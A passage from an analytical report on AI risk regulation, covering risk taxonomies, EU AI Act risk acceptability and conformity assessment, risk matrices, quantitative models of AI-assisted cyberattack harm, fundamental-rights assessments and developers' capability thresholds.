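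**Consulting affected people** can reveal problems that developers are badly placed to see. A teenager who shares a phone with her parents might point out that the chatbot displays her earlier questions about contraception. The Code gives interviews, surveys and community consultations as examples of methods, particularly for learning about effects on vulnerable groups, but does not require any particular one. Recital 65 of the AI Act mentions involving outside stakeholders "when relevant", and only in choosing how to manage risks, by which point the provider may already have overlooked problems like the teenager's.

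### Weaknesses of the classifications

Many categories overlap. If the chatbot invents a dose and a patient trusts it, an assessor using the MIT domains could call this misinformation, overreliance or a lack of capability. NIST's twelve risks also overlap. NIST suggested sorting them into technical risks, misuse and wider effects on society, but it acknowledged that some risks cut across these categories and placed data privacy in all three. An assessor who counts risks by category may therefore count the same danger several times. Overlap can also lead two teams to each assume that the other is handling a risk.

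The difficulty arises partly because some categories, such as "environmental impacts", describe what is harmed, while others, such as "confabulation", describe something the system does. Two careful assessors can therefore classify the same risk differently without either making a mistake.

Regulators can measure how often this happens. Suppose two assessors each label 100 risks as either misuse or malfunction, and they agree on 70. If both use the two labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The assessors achieved only 40% of the possible improvement over chance. If a regulator added up their reports, its counts of misuse and malfunction would partly reflect who had labelled each risk.

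Slow social harms are also difficult because no single day's output causes them and no single provider can be sure of its own share. NIST gives the example of disinformation gradually weakening trust in public institutions. A related problem is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same model for important decisions. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's ranking tool can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same tool, she may be rejected everywhere, even though each employer's own assessment shows the same modest error rate. The Illinois definition excludes most such harms because it requires a single incident. The AI Act could cover the applicant's right to equal treatment, but a provider usually can't see the whole labour market.

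Assessing systems separately can also miss risks that arise when they interact. Tests of the chatbot may show that it rarely makes mistakes, and tests of the pharmacy's ordering system may show that it follows instructions accurately. If the two are connected, a rare mistake by the chatbot can still lead to a large delivery of the wrong medicine. The MIT repository has a category for multi-agent risks, and the Code lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk. Under Recital 65, providers of high-risk systems should consider how a system interacts with its environment. A category can only remind an assessor to look for these risks. Somebody would still have to test the combined systems, and the chatbot's provider may not know which pharmacies have connected it to their software.

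### Whether the law should impose one taxonomy

At present, two providers of medical chatbots could submit lists of 12 and 40 risks, and an authority could not easily tell whether the longer list reflected a worse product or a more careful search. Common categories would make gaps visible, and a provider that had written nothing under privacy would have to explain why. Authorities could also compare the risks that providers predicted with the incidents that later occurred, and small companies wouldn't have to invent their own classification. Slattery argues that the existing fragmentation hinders coordinated responses to AI risks. Shared categories already make some comparisons easier. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks and other subjects they cover.

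A compulsory list would also have serious drawbacks. It would age quickly. For example, NIST's 2024 supplement reported research finding that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provided, but that research tested models far weaker than those of 2026. A compulsory list might also encourage companies to stop looking for risks once they had covered every item on it. One taxonomy for both lift controls and medical chatbots would have to be either very long or too general to be much use.

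Another concern is that a government can change which risks an official document mentions for reasons that have little to do with new evidence, as the White House's instruction to NIST shows. NIST's framework is voluntary, so companies can still assess misinformation even if the revised text omits it. But if a compulsory taxonomy defined the whole of a company's duty, removing a category would also remove the duty to assess that risk.

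These objections are stronger against a taxonomy that limits what assessors look for than against one that providers use only to label their results. A law could let providers search for risks with whatever methods suited the product and then require them to report what they found under common headings, including one for risks that fit nowhere else. This would make reports easier to compare without discouraging providers from reporting unusual risks. If a government later deleted a heading, trends would become harder to follow, but providers would still have to look for the risk. Regulators would need to publish worked examples and check whether different assessors applied the labels in the same way. The Code already combines a short compulsory list with an open search, though it doesn't require common labels for the additional risks that signatories find.

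## Estimating risks and deciding whether they are acceptable

A list of risks doesn't show which ones matter most. The provider of the medical chatbot still has to work out how often patients will get a wrong dose, how badly it could hurt them, and whether the product is safe enough to sell. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make these judgements but gives little guidance on how to make them.

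### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider to document a risk management process and repeat it throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the risks, estimates and evaluates them, takes measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The measures come in a set order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For example, the chatbot could make parents choose between pounds and kilograms before they enter a child's weight. For risks that design can't eliminate, the provider adds controls where appropriate, such as a filter that blocks any dose above the safe maximum. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training, for example by telling clinics not to use the chatbot for newborns. This order is common in product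 safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

The provider must also test the system before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. For example, the provider might decide that the chatbot may give a wrong dose in no more than one of every 10,000 test conversations. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to accept a poor result afterward.

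In practice, the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. The European Commission's text of Article 9 of the AI Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments, contains no scale for severity, no formula for combining severity with probability, and no criterion for an acceptable risk. It requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. One company could accept a wrong dose in every 10,000 conversations and its competitor one in every million, and both could have followed the required process. A market surveillance authority might find the first company's figure far too high, but the Act contains no other figure it could cite.

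The wording also leaves a smaller gap, because Article 9(2) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use, while foreseeable misuse appears in point (b). Read alone, this would let a provider estimate the risks of misuse without addressing them. But a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they have evaluated under any of the points, so the narrow reading would probably fail.

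Before the Act became law, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable. It supported amendments that would have introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, along with more guidance from regulators. The final text limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, but it has no express cost-benefit test. A provider therefore can't be sure whether "technically feasible" includes a safeguard that works but would double the product's price.

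Companies whose products already fall under other EU laws may combine the risk procedures those laws require with those of the AI Act. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law protects people equally well. A medical device maker could eventually need only one risk assessment instead of two.

### What the standards add

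The most relevant standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German consultation on it ran until 11 November 2026. The draft turns Article 9 into a sequence of tasks with records to keep. It requires a policy for setting acceptability criteria, competent staff, a risk management plan and a file containing the results. It also has separate processes for deciding whether individual risks and the overall risk are acceptable.

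The draft would make the provider's reasoning much easier to check. An assessor could ask for the criteria, see when the company adopted them, and compare them with the test results. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must set their own objective criteria, considering the generally acknowledged state of the art, which means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The company that accepts one wrong dose in 10,000 conversations would have to justify that figure with evidence, which is an improvement, but it would still choose the figure itself.

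Much of this comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, which also leaves acceptable levels to the manufacturer. ISO 14971 estimates the probability of harm from how often a dangerous situation arises and how often that situation leads to harm. Suppose the chatbot recommends a wrong dose in one of 10,000 conversations, and one in 20 patients who receive such advice follows it and falls ill. The probability of harm is then 1 in 200,000 per conversation, so about ten patients fall ill in a year with two million conversations. Separating the two estimates also helps show where to intervene. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, while a pharmacist who checks prescriptions would catch some of them before patients took the medicine.

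ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer weigh a risk against the medical benefit if the risk remains too high after every practicable measure has been taken. This works reasonably well for a heart valve, because the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit. But with software that ranks job applicants, the employer saves time and the applicants bear most of the risk.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is a finished standard on AI risk, but it offers guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own circumstances. It builds on ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a lawsuit from an injured patient and a competitor's better product are both risks to the company. The new draft, by contrast, covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly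 excludes risks faced by organisations. A company could follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and still give too little weight to harm that doesn't affect its own objectives.

### Risk matrices and scores

Many companies estimate risks with a matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. The assessor places each risk in a cell, whose colour or label gives the risk level. Matrices are quick to fill in and easy for a company's board to read. The Code of Practice accepts them, along with scores and probability distributions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code's examples range from pairs of verbal labels, such as "unlikely" and "high", to percentages paired with damage in euros.

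The main flaw of a risk matrix is that one cell can contain very different risks. For example, a cell might cover probabilities of 1 to 10% and losses of $1 million to $10 million. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, then ranges from $10,000 (1% of $1 million) to $1 million (10% of $10 million). Two risks can therefore have the same colour even though the expected loss from one is a hundred times larger.

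A matrix can put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $810,000 and falls in the cell just described. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million has an expected loss of $121,000, but it gets a higher rating because it falls in the next probability band. A company that addressed its highest-rated risks first would deal with the smaller risk before the larger one.

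Multiplying scores creates a similar problem because it treats positions on a scale as quantities. Suppose an assessor scores probability and severity from 1 to 5, and each step stands for a tenfold increase. A risk that scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity gets a product of 5, while a risk that scores 3 for both gets 9. Yet both have the same expected loss, because the first is one hundredth as likely as the second and a hundred times as severe.

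Some scores also largely ignore likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The system scores a flaw mainly by its intrinsic characteristics rather than by how likely anyone is to exploit it in a given setting. Another method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, estimates the expected loss in dollars per year, so a company can compare a cyber risk with its other business risks.

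Risk matrices are still useful for sorting a long list of risks into those that need a proper estimate and those that don't. They become a problem when a team treats the colour as the final answer. Writing the estimated range beside each cell would take almost no effort and would show an auditor how much information is lost when only the colour is reported.

### Modelling a risk in numbers

A quantitative model breaks a risk into the events that must happen before anyone suffers harm, and then estimates each one. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 40 criminal groups each attempt 12 ransomware attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected annual harm is:

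40 × 12 × 0.05 × $2 million = $48 million

Now suppose the groups start using an AI model that writes malicious code and looks for weak points. Each group attempts 18 attacks a year, and 8% succeed:

40 × 18 × 0.08 × $2 million = $115.2 million

The model has added $67.2 million in harm a year. The extra attempts multiply the harm by 1.5 and the higher success rate by 1.6, for a combined factor of 2.4.

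An attack's success rate is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An attacker might have a 50% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of reaching the important computers, and then a 40% chance of encrypting them before anyone intervenes, which gives a success rate of 5%. If AI raises only the second probability, from 25% to 40%, the success rate rises to 8%. Defenders can use these estimates to see which step to protect, which they can't learn from a red cell in a risk matrix.

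The 8% is also the figure that nobody knows, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Success rate with AI | Expected annual harm | Increase over $48 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $57.6 million | $9.6 million |
| 5% | $72 million | $24 million |
| 8% | $115.2 million | $67.2 million |
| 12% | $172.8 million | $124.8 million |
| 16% | $230.4 million | $182.4 million |

If experts consider any success rate from 4% to 16% plausible, the estimate of the added harm varies by a factor of 19. Estimated harm increases across the whole range, because the extra attempts outweigh the slight fall in the success rate at the low end. But a regulator that wanted to permit at most $50 million of added harm could not tell whether this model complied.

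A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each node is a quantity, such as the attacker's chance of getting into a computer network, and each arrow marks a dependency. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, and that attacks succeed 8% of the time if it can and 5% of the time if it can't. The overall success rate is then 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 5% = 7.1%. When a new test settles whether the model has the ability, the analyst updates that node, and the estimates that depend on it change accordingly.

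### What happened when researchers tried it

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm without useful AI, then estimated how that harm would change as AI models solved harder test tasks.

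No records link test scores to real attacks, so the researchers had to ask experts. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware against small companies, would have required 50 estimates per person, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. For each remaining estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their differences, and everyone estimated again.

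A computer combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result is a spread of possible totals, which reflects the experts' disagreement as a single figure would not.

Because the full process takes weeks or months, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm. No single factor explained the increase in every scenario, so regulators could miss a rise in the number of attacks if the law required them to monitor only how often attacks succeed.

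The comparison between the human and simulated experts is more informative than the totals. The two groups' probability estimates differed by about 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold for the same ransomware scenario. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

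AI even reduced the estimated harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges had long tails of very costly outcomes, which raised the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges without such tails. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the method. An auditor who saw only the final figure could easily have missed this.

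The models also leave out improvements in defences, which makes them too pessimistic, and assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for access by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the AI model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and a model that anyone can download may count as more than 1. As a rough illustration, restrictions that cut attackers' effective use by 90% would reduce the $67.2 million in the example to $6.72 million. Testing is needed to show whether real restrictions achieve anything like that, and the researchers had to assume the factors they used.

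Test scores also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, partly because models still had room to improve on it. The system they used as their benchmark for current ability solved 55% of the exercises. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best score was about 93%. They preferred a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model from before 2026 had completed. Two models released in April 2026 completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten in a first evaluation and six of ten in a later one. A mapping from scores to harm would need to be redone roughly as often as developers release models.

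An average can also obscure the outcomes that the frontier laws address. Expected harm of $48 million a year could come from 24 attacks a year costing $2 million each, or from one attack every twenty years costing $960 million. Only the $960 million attack comes close to the state laws' $1 billion threshold for a single incident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount, which requires separate estimates of rare, extreme events.

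They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts may both call a risk "high" without knowing that one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects twice the damage. Once both have written down their numbers, they can look for evidence on the points where they differ.

### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

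Risk is easier to estimate in dollars for ransomware than for discrimination. Article 9 of the AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights, and Article 27 requires a separate impact assessment from some deployers of AI for the uses listed in Annex III. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out the assessment before first use, while a supermarket chain using the same software usually doesn't have to.

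The council must describe:

- how and for what process it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- which specific harms could affect them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the council will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The council then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 requires no scores and sets no threshold above which the council must abandon the software. It may still prevent harm, because an official who has to name the affected groups may realise that the software has never been tested with applicants who use a screen reader.

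The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a more detailed method called HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as voluntary guidance. Assessors start by examining the context, including the technology, its purpose and the people it affects, to decide how thorough the work needs to be. They involve those people, assess the possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and write a plan to prevent or reduce the harm. They repeat the work as circumstances change.

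Under HUDERIA, assessors consider the probability of a harm and its severity, which depends on scale (how serious the harm is for each person), scope (how many people it affects) and reversibility (how far anyone can put it right). If a council's software wrongly rejects an applicant for a summer job, the scale is fairly small, and a human can reconsider the application the following week. If software wrongly leads officials to take a child into care, a later correction can't give the family back the lost months. If the two errors were equally frequent, a method that recorded only frequency would treat them alike.

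Claudio Novelli and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), propose assessing risk in specific scenarios rather than by a system's broad area of use. They adapt a model from climate science that divides risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the measures taken in response. For the council's software, the hazard might be a bias against career breaks. Exposure depends on how many applicants have taken one, and vulnerability depends on how easily they can find work elsewhere. The response depends on whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. The assessor then weighs the interference with rights against the system's benefits, much as a court does in a proportionality test. The same software could pose a low risk in one council and a high risk in another, and the fixed list in Annex III can't show that difference.

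### Whether rights can be scored

Critics object that such methods treat a right as a quantity to trade against convenience. A benefit to the average applicant does not justify violating one person's right not to suffer discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and other human-rights harms are difficult to express even as rough scores, and that scholars see conceptual and practical problems in describing them in risk-management terms.

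A single error total can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a ranking tool wrongly rejects 2% of 9,000 native speakers and 6% of 1,000 non-native speakers, which makes 180 + 60 = 240 errors. An update lowers the rate for native speakers to 1.5% but raises it for non-native speakers to 8%. The total falls to 135 + 80 = 215, but the tool is now worse by the standards of equal treatment, because non-native speakers face more than five times the error rate of native speakers, up from three times.

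Defenders of the methods can reply that the same numbers made the problem visible. Without them, the provider could have written "low risk of bias" and nobody could have shown otherwise. Courts also weigh interferences with rights against other interests without using a common unit. An assessor can likewise record that a harm affects 80 people, lasts a year and is hard to reverse without assigning a value to anyone's dignity.

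The objection is convincing against adding all the effects into one total, but less so against measuring them. A sensible assessment would report error rates separately for each group and treat unlawful discrimination as unacceptable, whatever the benefits elsewhere. Lawful but harmful effects would still require judgement, and people from the affected groups should have a say in it. The draft European standard has an annex on acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so a provider could follow the standard without applying those criteria.

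Article 9 makes the difficulty worse by requiring a judgement on the overall residual risk. Suppose an update to the medical chatbot prevents five poisonings a year but makes its advice in Polish worse. Traditional safety engineering sometimes accepts a new risk if other risks fall by at least as much. The Act doesn't specify whether a gain in safety can make up for a loss of equality.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

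Most developers of frontier models set thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than for acceptable harm. They test whether a model has reached a threshold and promise stronger safeguards once it has. This is practical because a company can test whether its model finds software flaws but can't directly observe next year's attacks. However, a capability threshold doesn't measure residual risk, which is the harm that remains after safeguards are applied.

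The thresholds are also hard to compare. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind set its threshold for cyberattacks at a level of assistance that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its threshold by what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company continued to test for cyberattack capabilities. Anterola and colleagues, who compared the texts, point out that a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

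One proposal would set a common minimum by requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes a 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. The budget is fixed because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing with little compute; in earlier tests, a tenfold increase improved results by up to 59%. The lower end of a confidence interval must also exceed zero, which is meant to prevent decisions based on one lucky run. But with the type of interval proposed, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and would otherwise pass as harmless. More attempts would make the test fairer but cost more.

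Even a good common threshold would currently have no legal force. California penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a weaker threshold than its competitors.

Some developers also compare a new model with what is already available and accept it if it adds little risk. This added risk, called marginal risk, excludes dangers that would exist without the model. But the baseline can rise with each release. If five successive models each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 61%, although each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Ziosi and colleagues warn that inconsistent baselines can let the absolute risk rise unnoticed. A regulator could prevent this by fixing a baseline year.

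### Risk tiers and safety margins in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives developers' thresholds more structure. Companies that sign it must analyse each systemic risk by modelling how it could lead to harm and estimating its probability and severity. They must then compare the results with acceptance criteria they set and justified in advance. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't yet reached. The tiers may also use other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself.

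Under the European Commission's text, a signatory's framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier the company's models have reached so far. The estimate gives the company and the EU's AI Office some time to prepare. For example, a developer that expects to reach a tier in six months but needs a year to build the safeguards would know early enough to delay the model.

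The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model needs further safeguards to be acceptable if it completes 20% of simulated attacks, and the model completes 17% in tests. The tests may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, users may later find better ways to prompt it, or attackers may disable a safeguard. With a margin of five percentage points, the company would have to act at 15%. The Code specifies what the margin should account for but not how large it should be, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often have no margin at all.

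If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, reassess the risk, and use the result to decide whether to continue developing or selling the model. If it goes ahead, it must explain why. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can challenge each step of the argument separately. Safety cases are less suitable for poorly defined risks, because even a persuasive argument about known dangers can't rule out unknown ones.

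The Code therefore specifies several things that Article 9 does not, including when to set the criteria and how to allow for uncertainty. The company still makes the most important decision, which is how much risk is too much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even under uncertainty, so that people can see when they are approaching one. The Code permits quantitative thresholds but also accepts verbal ones such as "moderate".

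### Reducing risk as far as practicable

Another approach is to require companies to reduce risk until further reductions are no longer worth the effort. Safety engineers call this ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Having the chatbot confirm a child's weight takes a few seconds, so the provider could not justify leaving it out. Requiring a doctor to read every answer before a patient sees it would prevent more errors, but might be so expensive that the service would close.

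The ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) standard suits a fast-changing technology because it becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper, so legislators don't have to amend a statute when a better filter appears. A company must also explain why it rejected a particular measure, which gives an auditor something concrete to examine.

Used alone, though, this approach permits any risk that is too expensive to reduce. If no affordable safeguard stopped a model from helping to design biological weapons, the company could say it had done everything practicable and release the model. The approach also requires an estimate of what each safeguard achieves, which would be uncertain in the same way as the 8% in the ransomware example. Other industries therefore combine it with an upper limit on risk.

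### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For aircraft that together fly 50 million hours a year, this means at most one such failure every twenty years. The Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, so aircraft makers can't relax it in response to competitors.

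A public limit of this kind would supply what Article 9 lacks, but proving compliance is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, and for once in a billion, about three billion. Aviation and nuclear engineers avoid running so many trials by measuring how often individual components fail and calculating what happens when several fail together. A language model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Attackers also search for inputs that make it fail, so random tests are weak evidence of how it will perform against them.

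Choosing the unit for a risk limit is another problem. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer per million conversations would give ten a day if it had ten million conversations a day. A limit per conversation would let the total harm grow with the number of users, while a limit per year would be stricter for a popular product than for an unpopular one that was equally safe per conversation.

These difficulties vary widely between systems. The AI component that stops a lift performs one task, engineers can count its operations, and a failure is obvious. A regulator could reasonably set a maximum failure rate for it now. A regulator could also set a provisional limit on how often a medical chatbot gives wrong doses, and tighten it as providers report incidents. For an AI-enabled biological attack, there is no failure rate to measure, so a numerical limit would rest almost entirely on expert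 estimates like those in the cyber study, where two panels could differ tenfold. A regulator could still require developers to use the same scenarios and state their assumptions, and could decide for itself which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

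## Choosing between self-assessment and an outside assessor

Even after a provider judges a high-risk system's remaining risks acceptable, the system needs a conformity assessment before it can be sold in the EU. This assessment checks the system against all the AI Act's requirements, which also cover training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines whether the provider may do the assessment alone or must involve a notified body.

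### The three routes in Article 43

A provider can find its route by answering up to three questions:

1. Is the system high-risk because of a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices? Then the provider follows the procedure in that law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it, even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
2. If not, does its use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment and credit scoring? Then the provider assesses the system itself, under a procedure called internal control.
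3. If the system is biometric (point 1 of Annex III), has the provider applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must use a notified body.

"Common specifications" are rules that the European Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. According to the Commission's *Article 43*, they count in the same way as standards. None of the three routes applies to AI in machinery, cars or aircraft, because the EU is writing the AI requirements into the laws on those products.

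| Route | Who assesses | What they examine | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | The quality management system, the technical documentation, and whether development and monitoring match that documentation | The provider's own declaration of conformity |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | A notified body | The quality management system and technical documentation, with further tests if needed, then periodic audits | An approval of the quality system and a certificate for the documentation, followed by the provider's declaration |
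| Product law | Usually a notified body | Whatever the product law requires, plus the AI Act's requirements | Normally a certificate under the product law, followed by one declaration covering both laws |

Under internal control, the provider must check both its quality management system and its technical documentation, according to the text of Annex VI in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. A quality management system is a company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The technical documentation describes a particular AI system, including its training data and test results.

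A notified body reviews much the same documents as a provider does under internal control, but Annex VII also lets it examine the training data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The body also returns after approval to audit the quality system, while internal control involves no such visits. On either route, a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

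### Three systems, three procedures

The software that ranks job applicants falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control. The provider's staff check that the company's procedures meet the Act and that the documentation supports its claims about matters such as accuracy and oversight. The provider then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. Nobody outside the company has to see the test results before the first employer uses the software, even if the provider followed none of the standards. Internal control also applies in this way to seven of Annex III's eight areas.

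A system that searches a railway station's camera footage for people on a watch list is remote biometric identification, so the third question matters. Software that only confirms that a phone's user is its owner is not on the list of high-risk uses. Without a complete set of standards, the provider needs a notified body and may choose any that is designated for such systems. If the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead, according to *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a reproduction of the legal text. For EU institutions, this authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

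Once complete standards exist, a provider that follows them can do its own assessment of any Annex III system, even one for face recognition, instead of using an outside assessor.

Software that looks for strokes in brain scans is a medical device. A missed stroke can kill, so the software belongs in class III, the EU's highest risk class for medical devices. Its provider can have a notified body either examine the quality system and technical documentation, or examine a representative version and then check that the products match it. In both cases, the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Most devices in class I, the lowest class, need no notified body, so AI in them isn't high-risk under the product route.

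### Procedures borrowed from product law

The EU reused existing product procedures so that manufacturers would not need two separate assessments. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those procedures suit AI. It records which procedures each product law in Section A allows for each kind of product. Most of the laws draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H, that the EU set out in 2008. In module B, for example, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and in module C the manufacturer makes sure that later units match it.

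Examining a product once before sale works for a wooden toy, because every copy is as safe as the first if the factory hasn't changed anything. An AI system may change after the examination because it keeps learning, or its results may worsen because users react to it in ways that feed back into its data. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a system that gradually becomes more biased. They conclude that an assessor should examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and keep doing so after the sale. Annex VII largely requires this. But modules B, C, F and G include no audit of the quality system, and the module closest to Annex VII is available only for lifts and cableways.

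All four researchers work for the German Accreditation Body, though they write in their own names. Their employer might benefit from more outside assessment, but their argument relies on legal texts that anyone can check.

The original Article 43(3) added the AI Act's checks on technical documentation to the product procedure but omitted its check on the quality system, which was a weakness. The Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal added the quality system check but deleted the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a notified body could then have approved a manufacturer's procedures without testing the AI. The European Parliament and Council put both checks into the final text, along with the follow-up audits from Annex VII. This meets the main objection to the procedures, at least on paper. The article by Jacobs and colleagues appeared a week before the amended law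 and discusses only the proposal.

Jacobs and colleagues' objection to the classification of products still stands. AI software that a company builds on a doctor's prescription for one patient, to guide treatment decisions where a mistake could be fatal, would be a class III device. But EU medical device law exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment unless they are class III implants. Because no notified body is required, the software is not high-risk under the product route, so the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy don't apply either. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make.

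### When AI in a product requires an outside assessor

Manufacturers were concerned that adding AI to a product might oblige them to hire a notified body. Under the revised Article 43(3), a high-risk AI safety component does not by itself create this obligation, which has to come from the product law.

A manufacturer can lose the option of self-assessment when its product relies on AI for safety. For example, a toy robot might use AI to stop its arm when a child's finger is in the way. EU toy law lets the maker assess the robot without an outside assessor if it has applied the harmonised toy standards. Because of the AI, the maker must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. If those AI standards or specifications are still missing when the Act's rules for products start to apply in August 2028, the maker will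 need a notified body.

Jacobs and colleagues argued that the AI in such toys must be high-risk. Read literally, the Act did not class it that way, because the maker could avoid outside assessment by following standards, but on that reading the condition about AI standards would never have applied to anything. The amended article supports this view, since it keeps the condition and adds that classifying a product as high-risk does not take away the option of relying on standards. It's less clear who reviews the quality system of a toymaker that uses this option. The article now applies Annex VII's checks on quality systems to products in general, and those checks are written as if a notified body is involved.

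### Assessments under the AI Office

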